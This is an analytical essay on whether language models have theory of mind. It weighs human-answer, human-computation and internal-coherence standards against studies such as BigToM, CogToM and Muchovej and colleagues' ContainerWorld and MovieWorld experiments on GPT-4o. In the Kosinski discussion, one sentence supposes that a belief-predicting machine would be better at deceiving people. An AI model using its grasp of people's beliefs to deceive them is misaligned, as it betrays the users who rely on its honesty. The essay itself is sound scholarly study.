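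The same experiment shows the difference between correct and typical answers. GPT-4 leaned the same way as people when the ending gave a clue, but when the ending left the matter open, it said it was unsure in 42 of 90 cases (47%), compared with 28 of 303 (9%) for people. Those who hold models to the human standard can accept this difference if they care only about correct answers, but not if they want models to respond as people do.

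### Beliefs about beliefs about beliefs

The stories in Street and colleagues' study involve several characters with nested beliefs. The researchers count the respondent's own thought as one order, so "Tom thinks Anna wants the job" is third-order, because the reader judges that Tom thinks that Anna wants something. The Sally-Anne test, which is first-order in the usual count for false-belief tasks, would be second-order in theirs.

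They wrote seven stories of about 200 words, each with ten true-or-false statements about mental states and ten of similar length about plain facts. The factual statements test whether a respondent could follow the story and the long sentences. They collected 29,259 responses from people in the UK whose first language is English. Each person judged one statement, so nobody could improve with practice.

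The researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to "true" and "false" as the next word. The table gives the percentage of mental-state statements that adults and the two best models judged correctly.

| Order, as Street and colleagues count it | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| 3 | 95 | 95 | 93 |
| 4 | 73 | 79 | 82 |
| 5 | 82 | 77 | 98 |
| 6 | 93 | 71 | 82 |
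| All | 89 | 84 | 90 |

GPT-3.5 scored 52% overall and PaLM 59%. LaMDA answered "true" to everything and got 50%. Flan-PaLM is PaLM further trained to follow instructions, so the extra training seems to have made a large difference.

The adult scores in the table are based on majority votes, because Street and colleagues replaced all the human responses to each statement with the majority's answer. If 60% of people judged each statement correctly, adults would score 100%. GPT-4 therefore did about as well as a majority vote among adults, which is harder to match than a typical adult when most adults are right. The method also discards the distribution of people's answers, so the results can't be used to compare it with the distribution of GPT-4's.

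The most quoted finding, that GPT-4 exceeds adults at the sixth order, is weak. The difference was not statistically significant in the study's own test. Each order had only 14 statements, repeated under four conditions to make 56 trials. GPT-4 got 52 right and the adult majority got 46, so two statements could account for the gap. At the fifth order, adults did significantly better than GPT-4.

Adults' scores are also odd, because they rose from 82% at the fourth order to 98% at the fifth, which should be harder. Street and colleagues suggest that people may switch to a different mental process at the fifth order. They doubt that the stories caused the rise, since Flan-PaLM's scores show no such rise. But there were only 14 statements at each order, and it seems at least as likely that some of the fourth-order ones were confusing.

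Street and colleagues (2026) is the journal version of the same study. It came out in January 2026, but the researchers tested the models between February 2023 and January 2024, so the results describe GPT-4 rather than newer models.

### Newer models

Also in January 2026, Tong and colleagues released CogToM, which has 8,513 items covering 46 kinds of task. They tested 22 models, from Llama 2 to systems released in late 2025. The Llama 2 models scored between 45% and 55%, and the best, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, scored above 80%. The most familiar kinds of task are now close to useless for ranking good models, because the models' average score on many of them is above 90%.

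It is hard to relate any of this to adults, because CogToM, the benchmark with the widest range of tasks, has no ordinary human baseline. On this view, a model's score is meaningful only when compared with such a baseline. Forty-nine people helped check the items, but the nearest thing to a human score is how often two annotators, working separately, chose the same answer. Most of the annotators were graduate students whom the researchers had trained on the tasks, so they may agree more often than untrained adults would.

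Tong and colleagues found that, on most tasks, the models' average accuracy was close to the annotators' rate of agreement. The main exception was perception, which covers questions about what another person can see or otherwise sense. The annotators agreed on every answer, but the models' median accuracy was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This suggests that models consistently favored a particular wrong option.

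This result may be less damning than it looks. One task asks the respondent to work out how a scene appears from someone else's position, which takes spatial reasoning as well as theory of mind. The researchers made its items by swapping new objects into five examples, so a model that misunderstood one example would have repeated the mistake many times. The prompt also asked for only a letter, with no written reasoning, which could hurt models particularly on spatial problems.

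GPT-5.1 scored 96% on questions about emotions that a character is hiding, but 62% on the See-Know Task, which tests understanding of how seeing something leads to knowing it. Children learn the second much earlier than the first, and Tong and colleagues infer that models may only simulate theory of mind, using patterns in language. For someone who holds the human standard, GPT-5.1 falls short because adults pass both tasks and it doesn't, regardless of the order in which children learn them. Biased items don't explain the failure, because GPT-5.1 generated most of the items, and the researchers revised or discarded those where annotators disagreed with its answers.

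The most recent comparison with people uses games instead of stories. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 67 people and several models play an employee who chooses each round whether to work or shirk, while a computer-controlled employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer adapts to the employee, so employees do better if they anticipate what the employer expects. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned much less. All three improved when the researchers had them predict the employer's move before choosing their own, but only GPT-4.1 reached the human level, going from 18.5 points a round to 27.8. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with 184 other people, GPT-5 did better than the human players.

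A model could earn more without predicting its opponent better. DeepSeek's earnings rose from 18.0 to 25.1 with the new prompt, although its predictions were no better than chance. A human score provides a benchmark in this game, as it does for stories, but a model's score can rise for reasons other than theory of mind.

None of these studies includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the leading models at the end of 2026. CogToM covers no Claude or Gemini models. The claim that models have reached adult level therefore rests mostly on results from GPT-4, plus results from GPT-5 on two games.

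### What a pass supports

On this view, a pass means that the model answers questions of that kind about as well as an adult does. This is useful to the manager with the draft email. But "adult" here means someone like the people who took the test, and the adults compared with GPT-4 were native English speakers.

It is less safe to conclude that the model will do well on other kinds of question. If a woman can tell that her friend is hiding his disappointment, we don't need to check whether she understands that people who look into a box know what is inside. These abilities go together in humans, so psychologists can learn a lot from a short test. GPT-5.1's scores of 96% and 62% show that a model can do much better on one kind of question than on another. Someone who judges models by human answers therefore needs far more tests for a model than for a person, and needs people to take all of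 them.

Passing a theory of mind test does not establish that a model reasons as people do. Street and colleagues think GPT-4 and Flan-PaLM do more than exploit superficial patterns, but they do not firmly conclude that the models' scores reflect theory of mind.

Kosinski is bolder, though less so than the title of his first version suggests. He thinks GPT-4 probably answered some items from memory and others by using patterns in the wording, and he treats real tracking of the characters' beliefs as a third possibility. He also discusses John Searle's thought experiment, in which a man in a room answers questions in Chinese by following instructions, without understanding the language. Kosinski agrees that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but argues that a network of such rooms could. If each room copied one neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, the network would, in his view, have all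 the brain's abilities, including theory of mind. Since a single room has no theory of mind, the ability must appear somewhere between one room and the full copy. He leaves readers to decide whether today's models have reached that point.

The argument makes it hard to rule out theory of mind in a machine just because its parts are simple. It doesn't show that a language model resembles any stage between one neuron and a brain, since a large model could do well at these tasks and still be organized quite differently. Kosinski thinks that whether a model really has theory of mind hardly matters for practical purposes. He follows Alan Turing, who remarked that we politely assume other people think and don't argue the point each time we meet them. A machine that predicts what people believe will be better at settling quarrels and at deceiving us, whether or not it has a theory of mind in any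 deeper sense.

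## The view that models should compute as people do

A machine might settle quarrels as well as Kosinski expects without working out what anyone believes. Hu and colleagues would say it matched people's behavior but not their computation. They write the human inference as f(A) = M, where A is an action, M is the mental state people infer from it, and f is whatever procedure they use. A model has its own procedure, f′, and gives its own answer, M′. Most tests check whether M′ equals M, but Hu and colleagues want researchers to ask whether f′ equals f.

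### Same answers, same computation

Someone who says that a model "has theory of mind" may be making any of three claims:

1. The model gives the same answers as people.
2. It gets those answers by the same computation as people, whatever that computation is.
3. It uses the same computation, and the computation works like a theory: it includes an account of how mental states lead to actions, and it reasons backward from an action to the mental states behind it.

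Each claim includes the one before it, at least as long as nothing else, such as a confusing question, interferes with the answers.

Multiplication shows the difference between the first two claims. A program that stores every product up to 99 × 99 in a table gives the right answer to 47 × 86, as a careful person would. It satisfies the first claim on those problems but not the second, because a person would work out the answer. Hu and colleagues note that people sometimes use a lookup table too. Most of us remember 7 × 8, for example.

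Their other illustration is the mirror test, in which an experimenter puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and shows it a mirror. Touching the forehead counts as evidence of self-recognition. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but we would not conclude that it recognizes itself, or that the test is useless for children.

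Both tricks are easy to expose. The program has no answer for 100 × 101, and the robot would presumably touch its own forehead if it saw a dot on someone else's. A defender of the human-answer standard could say that these examples only show the need for longer tests. Hu and colleagues reply that no test could be long enough, because people use theory of mind in more situations than anyone can list. Developers can also train a model on the items it fails, which is like adding rows to the table. But if we know that a calculator does long multiplication, we can trust it on problems we have never tried. I think this is their best argument, and it implies that the computation matters mainly as a guide to untested cases.

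Centaur is a model trained to predict people's responses in psychology experiments. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that its accurate predictions show at most that it imitates people well on tasks described in words.

The distinction also explains why researchers who seem to contradict each other may both be right. Studies that credit models with theory of mind mostly rely on the first claim, while those that deny it often change a familiar story slightly, find that the model now fails, and conclude that it never computed its answers as people do.

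### What people might be computing

Checking whether a model computes as people do requires an account of what people compute. The leading candidate is inverse planning, which Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum set out in 2009. Planning goes from beliefs and desires to an action. For example, a woman who wants coffee and thinks there is some in the kitchen goes to the kitchen. An observer who assumes that she acts rationally can reason backward from her action to her beliefs and desires.

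Suppose Priya works on the third floor, next to a vending machine that sells crisps, and she walks down to the canteen. If she wanted crisps and thought the machine had some, she would have bought them there. Perhaps she wants soup, or she wants crisps and thinks the machine is empty. The observer chooses between these explanations by considering how likely each was before she set off. If Priya has just watched someone refill the machine, soup is the better guess.

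Inverse planning has two main alternatives. In simulation, the observer imagines being Priya and asks what would have sent her downstairs. In direct cue reading, the observer has learned which mental states go with which visible signs, and does not reason about causes. Inverse planning and simulation are not clearly distinct. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes inverse planning as inverting the observer's own way of choosing actions, which sounds a lot like simulation.

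The choice among these accounts affects what a test should measure and how to interpret the result. If people use inverse planning, their conclusions should change when the canteen moves next door, because the walk now takes Priya little effort. A test should therefore vary the effort required and the person's beliefs while keeping the action the same. If people simulate, their mistakes should be biased toward their own tastes and knowledge, and a tester would look for a similar bias in the model. If people read cues, a model that has only learned which words go together may be doing roughly what people do, and its failure in an odd situation could even count as a similarity to them.

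The Sally-Anne test cannot settle whether a model computes as people do. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) points out that a respondent can pass it with the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, without attributing any belief to Sally. Hu and colleagues think inverse planning has led to better tests, though they do not insist that it is the right account of how people infer mental states.

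### BigToM and the barista

One of the tests they recommend is BigToM, from Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues' *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023). It is built around a causal diagram in which a person's perceptions affect her beliefs, and her beliefs and desires together produce her actions. GPT-4 filled in the diagram to make 200 stories, and the researchers revealed or hid different parts of each story to make 5,000 test items.

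In one story, a barista called Noor wants to make a latte with oat milk and fills a pitcher with it. A coworker then swaps the oat milk for almond milk. If Noor sees the swap, she goes back to the fridge for oat milk; otherwise, she uses what is in the pitcher. The three main conditions test different steps in this sequence. The table shows how often GPT-4 correctly answered both the true-belief and false-belief versions of a story when the story did not state Noor's original belief.

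| Condition | What the story reveals | What the respondent infers | GPT-4, no example | GPT-4, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward belief | Whether Noor saw the swap | What she believes is in the pitcher | 97% | 97% |
| Forward action | Whether Noor saw the swap | What she will do | 79% | 98% |
| Backward belief | What Noor did | What she believes is in the pitcher | 40% | 53% |

The backward condition is the closest to inverse planning and the hardest to pass by reading cues. In the forward conditions, the words "sees" and "does not see" nearly reveal the answer. People found the backward condition difficult too, with 82% correct on the true-belief version and 72% on the false-belief version. Their mistakes are understandable, since Noor might open the fridge for some other reason.

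Gandhi and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's pattern of inferences resembled people's but was less reliable. The backward results suggest a less favorable reading. Without an example, GPT-4 got 86% of the true-belief versions right, 53% of the false-belief versions, and both versions of 40% of the stories. It therefore got exactly one version right in 59% of the stories, attributing the same belief to Noor whatever she did, usually that she knew about the swap. After the researchers showed it an example, which happened to be a false-belief story, that share fell to 47%, and in those stories the model now more often answered that she didn't know. The example seems to have changed the model's default answer as well as improved its reasoning.

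These results come from a March 2023 version of GPT-4 and are weak evidence about current models. GPT-4 scored about the same on stories that Claude 2 wrote as on its own, which eases the concern that testing it on its own stories is circular. A more basic limit is that BigToM records only answers. It can show that a model's answers change as inverse planning predicts, but another procedure could produce the same changes.

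### Correct answers with no reasoning

Another way to investigate the computation is to have the model write out its reasoning. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, researchers trained small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 3,200 questions about where people think an object is. They trained each model in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote out its reasoning and an answer, and was rewarded for a correct answer in the right format. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned from the correct answers alone. The training questions included beliefs nested up to three deep, and the researchers then tested the models on beliefs nested four deep.

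| Model | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After training on answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 23.8% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
| 3 billion | 27.5% | 88.2% | 92.7% |
| 7 billion, long-context version | 17.8% | 94.5% | 93.7% |

The smallest model far outscored the much larger GPT-4o, which scored 46.2%, but the smallest model's written reasoning was worthless. In one published example, it copied the placeholder "reasoning process here" from its instructions and then gave the correct answer. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 88% shorter, while its accuracy on a related test, Hi-ToM, nearly doubled.

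The long-context model wrote out who had left the room and what each character had seen. When the researchers gave this reasoning to GPT-4o-mini, its accuracy rose from 30.5% to 91.8%, and it still reached 77.3% when they removed the concluding sentence. The second result is weaker evidence of good reasoning than it seems, because the answer can also appear earlier in the text, as it does in the published example.

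A lack of written reasoning doesn't prove that a model failed to track beliefs, either. Most adults answer the Sally-Anne question without talking themselves through it, and a model could likewise track beliefs internally. A later study gives better grounds to suspect that a model isn't tracking them. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on similar stories. It scored higher as the questions got harder, from 73% on single beliefs to 94% on beliefs nested four deep, but barely improved on a different benchmark, OpenToM.

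In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found a likely reason. On Hi-ToM, a rule that uses only the object's location when one particular character left gets 95% of the questions right. They also trained models on four datasets in which they had found no such shortcut. On OpenToM, a model trained to reason before answering scored 89%, compared with 83% for one trained on answers alone. So explicit reasoning can help when a benchmark has no easy rule, though this doesn't make the reasoning human-like.

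### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine the computation directly, by changing a model's internal activity and seeing how this affects its answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, did this with Llama-3-70B and simple stories. In one story, Bob fills a container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee. They hypothesized that the model labels characters, objects and drinks by order of appearance, and uses these labels to find the right drink when asked a question.

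To test this, they copied the internal activity expected to hold the label from the model's run on a second story, where the answer was tea, into its run on the first story, where the answer was coffee. If the activity held the answer itself, the model should have output "tea". It output "beer", the drink in the first story that the copied label pointed to. This is strong evidence that, at least on these stories, the model uses a systematic method rather than a table of memorized answers.

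In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) asked whether such a method is specific to beliefs. In their stories, Alice sees a food truck on one street, and its owner moves it while she is watching or after she has left. In a matching set, someone photographs the truck before or after the move. In a third set, written as computer code, a variable either keeps an old value or changes along with the original.

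In Qwen2.5-14B, largely the same middle-layer components responded when a belief, a photograph or a variable was out of date, and other components in later layers then retrieved the answer. Adding the "out of date" signal from photographs to stories about Alice shifted the model's answers slightly more than adding the signal from belief stories did. The signal from code had about three-quarters of the effect. Transfer in the other direction was weaker, so the mechanism is shared but not identical across the three.

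People may do this differently, since brain-imaging studies generally find that one region, the right temporoparietal junction, responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, though some work questions this. But a specialized region could carry out the same kind of comparison, and Sahin and colleagues do not rule out other circuits in the model that deal only with beliefs. Both studies concern what a character believes or will do, given what she has seen. Neither examines how models infer a belief or desire from an action, so neither shows whether models use inverse planning.

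### Does the method have to be human?

The main objection to the computation standard is that it could penalize a model just for computing differently from people. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the tendency to treat any departure from the human strategy as a sign that a model lacks real competence. If a model learned to add any two numbers by a method no person uses, it would be odd to say that it can't add. A model that had only memorized a table of sums would be different, because it would fail on new problems. Millière and Rathkopf judge a method by whether it is general and flexible.

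They also consider the argument that humans are the only proper standard because they are the only undisputed example of this kind of thinking. They accept that researchers have to start from human abilities, but as a guide to what to look for in a model, not as conditions it must meet.

The two sides agree about the lookup table, so the multiplication example doesn't support either side over the other. Hu and colleagues could also reply that they never said a different method must be bad. Their second claim is that the model computes as people do, and a model with its own excellent method doesn't satisfy it. They could add that a shared method gives us a reason to expect the model to succeed and fail where people do. We would have to discover the weak points of an unfamiliar method, however general it was.

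This reply works well for a psychologist who wants to use a model to study people, but it is less convincing as an account of what theory of mind is. If an alien could reliably work out what we believe and want, few people would insist on examining its brain before saying it had theory of mind.

It is also unclear how similar two computations must be to count as the same. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to compare activity spread across a network with a description of the mind in terms of beliefs and desires. At a coarse level, a model that keeps Alice's outdated belief apart from the truck's real location does what a person does, but at a finer level, looking up labels by order of appearance may have no human counterpart. A single model may also use several methods at once. Millière and Rathkopf cite small networks that learned a general method for clock arithmetic but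 kept making mistakes for a while because answers they had memorized earlier interfered with it.

Even if researchers agreed on a level of comparison, they would need to know which computation people use, and psychologists have not settled that. For now, researchers can use the standard to rule out a model that relies on a lookup table or a crude shortcut, but not to confirm that any model computes as people do.

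## The view that models should be judged by internal coherence

In their February 2026 paper on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, Muchovej and colleagues argue that theory of mind is a theory, and that anyone who has it must use a single causal model of how mental states lead to actions. That causal model should both predict what people will do and explain what they have done. It need not be the one humans use, so researchers can apply this standard without first settling how people work out each other's beliefs and desires.

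Hu and colleagues' most demanding claim requires a model to have a theory and to perform the same computation as humans. Muchovej and colleagues ask only for the theory, which a researcher can look for by checking whether the model is internally coherent.

### A theory that need not be ours

The argument draws on psychologists' "theory theory", the view that our everyday understanding of minds has the structure of a scientific theory. Gopnik (1996), in *The Scientist as Child*, describes theories as abstract, coherent systems of entities and rules that provide predictions, explanations and interpretations, and argues that children build them much as scientists do. Children needn't reflect on their methods to do this, because people can use such rules without being aware of them, as she thinks scientists often do. Gopnik and Wellman, in *Reconstructing constructivism*, later restated the view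 in terms of probabilistic causal models, a form close to the one Muchovej and colleagues use.

A theory can be wrong and still be a theory. Astronomers used Ptolemy's system, which put the Earth at the center of the universe, to predict the positions of the planets for centuries. Muchovej and colleagues point out that theory of mind varies even among the creatures usually credited with it. Children's causal models differ from adults', other primates' models differ from humans', and there is some variation across human cultures.

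A three-year-old might expect Sally to look for her marble in Anne's box, where it really is. When Sally goes to the basket instead, the child might conclude that Sally must want something else in there. Her prediction and explanation are both wrong by adult standards, but they are consistent with each other, since both follow from the idea that people go where the things they want are. She would get no credit for this consistency if her answers were scored against adult responses.

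In *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks*, a short early version of the study, Muchovej, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe two ways a benchmark score could mislead. A language model could score well by imitating human answers, with no causal model behind them, and one with a coherent but alien theory of mind could score badly.

Muchovej and colleagues argue that this distinction matters even if a model's answers are good, because a model with a theory of mind should make reasonable judgments in situations far from its training data. This resembles Hu and colleagues' argument about the calculator, but it is too strong. Coherence makes a model's answers in new situations easier to predict, but it doesn't make them right. A model that coherently expected people to walk toward food they dislike would give bad answers everywhere.

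*Theory Theory To The Max* explains that advocates of simulation deny that people rely on a theory when they predict and explain behavior. If they are right, it seems odd to demand a theory from a machine. In practice this would change little, because someone who simulates another person uses her own decision-making for both prediction and explanation, so her answers should still fit together. The objection is more serious if people rely on cues, because a person who has learned one set of associations for predicting actions and another for explaining them has no particular reason to be consistent.

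The word "theory" can't settle whether models should be judged by internal coherence, because researchers require different things of a theory. Premack and Woodruff's reasons for choosing the word imply a weaker requirement than a unified causal model. Gopnik's requirement is stronger in one respect, since she also expects theories to change in response to counterevidence. GPT-4o saw each scene separately, so the study could not show whether it would revise its expectations of someone who repeatedly acted against them.

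*LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts* (2026) also treats theory of mind as a causal theory, but argues without an experiment that language models can't have one because they can't learn or understand causal relations. If that premise is right, testing individual models is pointless. Muchovej and colleagues leave open whether language models can have a theory of mind, and a model could pass their tests.

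### Three criteria

Muchovej and colleagues want a model's theory of mind to be coherent, abstract and consistent. By "coherent" they mean that the model combines costs, beliefs and desires in a systematic way when it predicts an action. A model is not coherent in this sense if it takes account of a long walk in one scene but ignores it in a nearly identical one.

Abstractness means giving the same pattern of answers in situations that differ only on the surface. Someone who understands that people will go out of their way to avoid a fruit they dislike should be able to apply the same idea to disliked films.

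A model is consistent if its predictions of people's actions agree with its inferences about their mental states. If it predicts that only people who dislike apples would walk past them, it should infer that a person who walks past apples dislikes them.

Their "coherence" is narrower than internal coherence in the broad sense, which includes both abstractness and consistency. They also test it with a different comparison, between GPT-4o's predictions and those of a formula for human reasoning.

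### Fruit and films

ContainerWorld is a set of scenes about Jason, a box and a basket. Each container holds apples, oranges or both, so there are nine ways to fill the pair. Jason can't see inside, and his beliefs about the contents can also take nine forms. He likes both fruits, only apples or only oranges. He never dislikes both, because then he would have no reason to open either container. This gives 9 × 3 × 9 = 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents.

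For each combination, the researchers described the scene to GPT-4o, including the containers' real contents, and asked which container Jason would open. The real contents should make no difference, because Jason acts on what he believes, so the 243 questions amount to 27 questions, each repeated nine times with different irrelevant facts. Many of the 243 are also small false-belief tasks.

GPT-4o had to give its answer as a single word in a fixed place in its reply, so the researchers could read off the probabilities it assigned to "box" and "basket". If "box" had a probability of 0.6 and "basket" 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, they would rescale the two to 0.75 and 0.25. The full set of these probabilities is GPT-4o's forward model, its mapping from beliefs, desires and circumstances to predicted actions.

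In MovieWorld, a man is at a foreign film festival and doesn't speak the language well enough to ask what is on. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Each lasts two hours, so he can't see both. Each film is action, romance or a mixture, and his beliefs about them may be false. Every scene in ContainerWorld has a counterpart in MovieWorld, with the earlier film corresponding to the box, the later film to the basket, and the two genres to the two fruits.

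The researchers also asked GPT-4o to infer the man's beliefs and desires from his action. In 54 questions for each world, they gave his desires and action and asked what he believed. In another 162, they gave his beliefs and action and asked what he desired. In the last 18, they gave only the actual contents and his action, and asked for both his beliefs and desires. Each question was a separate query, so GPT-4o could not see its earlier answers.

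### Turning a prediction around

The stricter of their two consistency checks uses Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. It is the same backward step as in inverse planning, except that it starts from the model's own predictions, whatever they are. For a man with known beliefs, the rule is:

P(desire | action) ∝ P(action | desire) × P(desire)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". We multiply the two terms for each possible desire, then rescale the results to add up to 1.

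Suppose a man believes the near box holds apples and the far basket holds oranges, and he walks to the basket. Before he moved, a model gave the probabilities in the middle column below. If his three possible tastes were equally likely beforehand, we get the last column by dividing each of these probabilities by their sum, 1.05.

| What he likes | Probability that he walks to the basket | Probability of this taste, now that he has |
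|---|---|---|
| Only oranges | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Only apples | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.10 | 0.10 |

(The last column adds up to 1.01 because of rounding.) Now we ask the model directly what the man likes. If it answers that he probably likes only apples, that answer contradicts its earlier predictions, and we can see this without knowing anything about his real tastes.

A second model might reverse the first two predictions, giving 0.05 for a man who likes only oranges and 0.90 for one who likes only apples. It predicts that people will walk toward fruit they dislike, so it is wrong about almost everyone. But if it then infers that this man likes only apples, its answers are consistent and it passes. Muchovej and colleagues illustrate such a case in the 2025 version and count the prediction and inference together as a success, although a conventional test would mark both wrong.

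They calculated the correlation, across all the reverse questions, between the probabilities that GPT-4o's predictions implied and the ones it gave directly. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 that they had no linear relationship. They expected a value close to 1.

The weak point is that the formulas in the 2025 version in effect assume the man's possible tastes were equally likely beforehand. Most people like both apples and oranges. Suppose the model thinks that 80% of people like both, 10% like only apples and 10% like only oranges. With the same predictions as before, "only oranges" gets 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.09, "both" gets 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.08, and "only apples" gets 0.005. After rescaling, these become 51%, 46% and 3%. A model that gave this answer would be consistent, but the check would compare its 46% for "both" with 10%. The researchers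 could have avoided this by asking GPT-4o about the man's tastes before telling it what he did.

For the other check, which does not depend on prior probabilities, the researchers put the mental state that GPT-4o inferred back into GPT-4o's forward model and tested whether this produced the action they had asked it to explain. In the example, "likes only oranges" passes because the model predicts that such a man will walk to the basket, while "likes only apples" fails. Muchovej and colleagues call this the more generous check, since many mental states can lead to the same action and the model has to find only one.

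It is also lenient toward a model that ignores the man's action and always gives the same explanation. Such a model would pass half the time, because any mental state it named would lead to one of the two possible actions.

### What GPT-4o did

In ContainerWorld, the human-like formula fitted GPT-4o's predictions better than any of five simpler alternatives, which each left out beliefs, desires, costs or some combination of them. In a draft, Muchovej and colleagues report that GPT-4o's predictions had 87% agreement with the human-like formula and 74% with the rule that Jason always opens the near box. They conclude that GPT-4o may have a coherent theory of mind.

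A model that always answered "box" would score almost as high as GPT-4o's 87%, because the formula's answer is the box in 85% of scenes. But the two percentages together show that GPT-4o's mistakes were mostly sending Jason across the room without a reason. It must have chosen the basket in 34 of the 36 scenes where the formula's answer is the basket because Jason had a reason to cross the room, and in 29 of the other 207.

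In MovieWorld, agreement with the formula fell to 60%, which is worse than always choosing the earlier film. By the same arithmetic, GPT-4o chose the later film in all 36 scenes where the formula gives that answer, but also in 97 of the other 207.

The table shows how closely GPT-4o's answers in the two worlds matched, along with most of the consistency results.

| Task | Correlation between the two worlds | Correlation with reversed predictions, MovieWorld | Inferred state produces the action, ContainerWorld | Inferred state produces the action, MovieWorld |
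|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the action | .48 | – | – | – |
| Infer beliefs | .78 | .03 | 78% | 81% |
| Infer desires | .18 | .57 | 58% | 83% |
| Infer both | .39 | .13 | 56% | 89% |

In ContainerWorld, none of the three kinds of inference correlated positively with the reversed predictions. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o failed both consistency checks in both worlds and that its theory of mind, if it has one, is neither abstract nor consistent. They allow, however, that the correlation of .78 for beliefs might reflect some abstract representation.

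The belief results are odd, however, because the inferences that matched best across the two worlds were almost unrelated to GPT-4o's predictions in MovieWorld. GPT-4o may have relied on the real contents, which every description included, and tended to answer as if the man knew them. It would then give similar answers in both worlds, whatever it predicted about his actions. This can't be the full explanation, since about 80% of the beliefs it inferred produced the right action, and ignoring the action would have given 50%.

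Muchovej and colleagues also write that GPT-4o's predictions and inferences are "unrelated", which is too strong for MovieWorld. A correlation of .57 for desires is moderate, and over 80% of its inferences there passed the more generous check. In the 2025 version, they described these percentages as "striking agreement", but in the 2026 paper they count them as a failure because a single causal model should have scored close to 100%.

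### Are the two worlds equivalent?

GPT-4o's different answers in the two worlds count against it only if the differences between the worlds are superficial. Walking fifty steps takes less than a minute, while seeing the later film means waiting an extra 85 minutes. But a festival visitor might welcome the time to have dinner, or doubt that he can find his seat in five minutes. A sensible person could easily weigh the walk and the wait differently.

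Muchovej and colleagues think the change from effort to time probably explains the lower agreement in MovieWorld. It may also explain most of the low correlation (.48) between action predictions. Suppose GPT-4o reasoned the same way in both worlds but gave waiting less weight than walking. Whenever it chose the basket for Jason, it would then choose the later film for the festival visitor in the matching scene, and it would also choose the later film in some other scenes. GPT-4o chose the basket 63 times and the later film 133 times, so even then the correlation between its choices could not be higher than about .54. The comparison is rough because the researchers correlated probabilities rather than choices, but .48 is weak evidence that GPT-4o reasoned differently about films.

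Mixtures also work differently for food and films. If Jason dislikes oranges, he can just take an apple from a mixed box, but a man who dislikes romance can't remove it from an action-romance film. When the earlier film is a mixture and the later one is pure action, it makes sense for him to wait, but the formula's answer is the earlier film. Similarly, a man who likes both genres might wait for a film that has both. Scenes of these two kinds could account for up to 36 of the 97 in which GPT-4o differed from the formula by choosing the later film.

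The wording may matter too. In the prompts that Muchovej and colleagues printed in 2025, the ContainerWorld question is which container the man "would" take fruit from, while the MovieWorld question is which screening he "should" go to. The second is a request for advice, and an adviser might care more about a good film than a short wait, or might go by what is really showing rather than what the man believes. GPT-4o apparently didn't go by what was really showing, at least in the 36 scenes where the formula gives the later film as the answer, since it chose that film whatever was on.

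These differences should also affect what GPT-4o infers about desires, since a choice reveals more about someone's tastes when he could easily have chosen the alternative. But the correlation for desires was only .18, and a different attitude to waiting is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Problems with the consistency checks

None of these differences undermines the consistency checks, because the checks stay within one world. They have other difficulties, such as questions in the more generous check that have no good answer. Suppose Jason likes both fruits and crosses the room to the basket, and the question is what he believes. According to the human-like formula, no belief would send him there, because the box always contains something he likes.

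A respondent who followed the formula perfectly could therefore pass only 83% of the belief questions in ContainerWorld and 72% of the desire questions. GPT-4o's 78% on beliefs is close to the maximum, and its 58% on desires looks better against a maximum of 72%. These limits are approximate, since GPT-4o's own predictions differed from the formula's. In MovieWorld it predicted the later film so often that more of the man's choices had an explanation, which helps account for its 83% on desires. The draft's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 54 or 162, so the researchers probably left out some replies.

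When GPT-4o had to infer both beliefs and desires, the formula always allowed an explanation. It still passed only 10 of the 18 questions of this kind in ContainerWorld (56%), barely more than it would have by ignoring what Jason did. This is the clearest sign of inconsistency in the study, though it rests on few questions.

Muchovej and colleagues (2025) printed an example question from each world, and both leave out what the man did. A model that wasn't told this could be expected to pass about half of the questions. GPT-4o passed 16 of 18 in MovieWorld, so the omission there is probably just a mistake in the printed example.

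The stricter check needs exact probabilities, which are hard to get for an answer with two parts. GPT-4o had to write whether the man likes apples and then whether he likes oranges. Suppose it initially gave "only apples" and "only oranges" equal probability. Once it had written that he dislikes apples, it would give a probability of almost 1 to his liking oranges. The recorded probabilities would then make "only apples" look nearly impossible, although it had been just as likely as "only oranges" at the start. Action predictions don't have this problem because they consist of one word.

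Muchovej and colleagues mention a different flaw in their method. It overestimates the probability of words that GPT-4o produces in pieces, such as "dislikes", which it produces as "dis" and "likes". This probably had little effect, because in this format almost nothing except "likes" could follow "dis".

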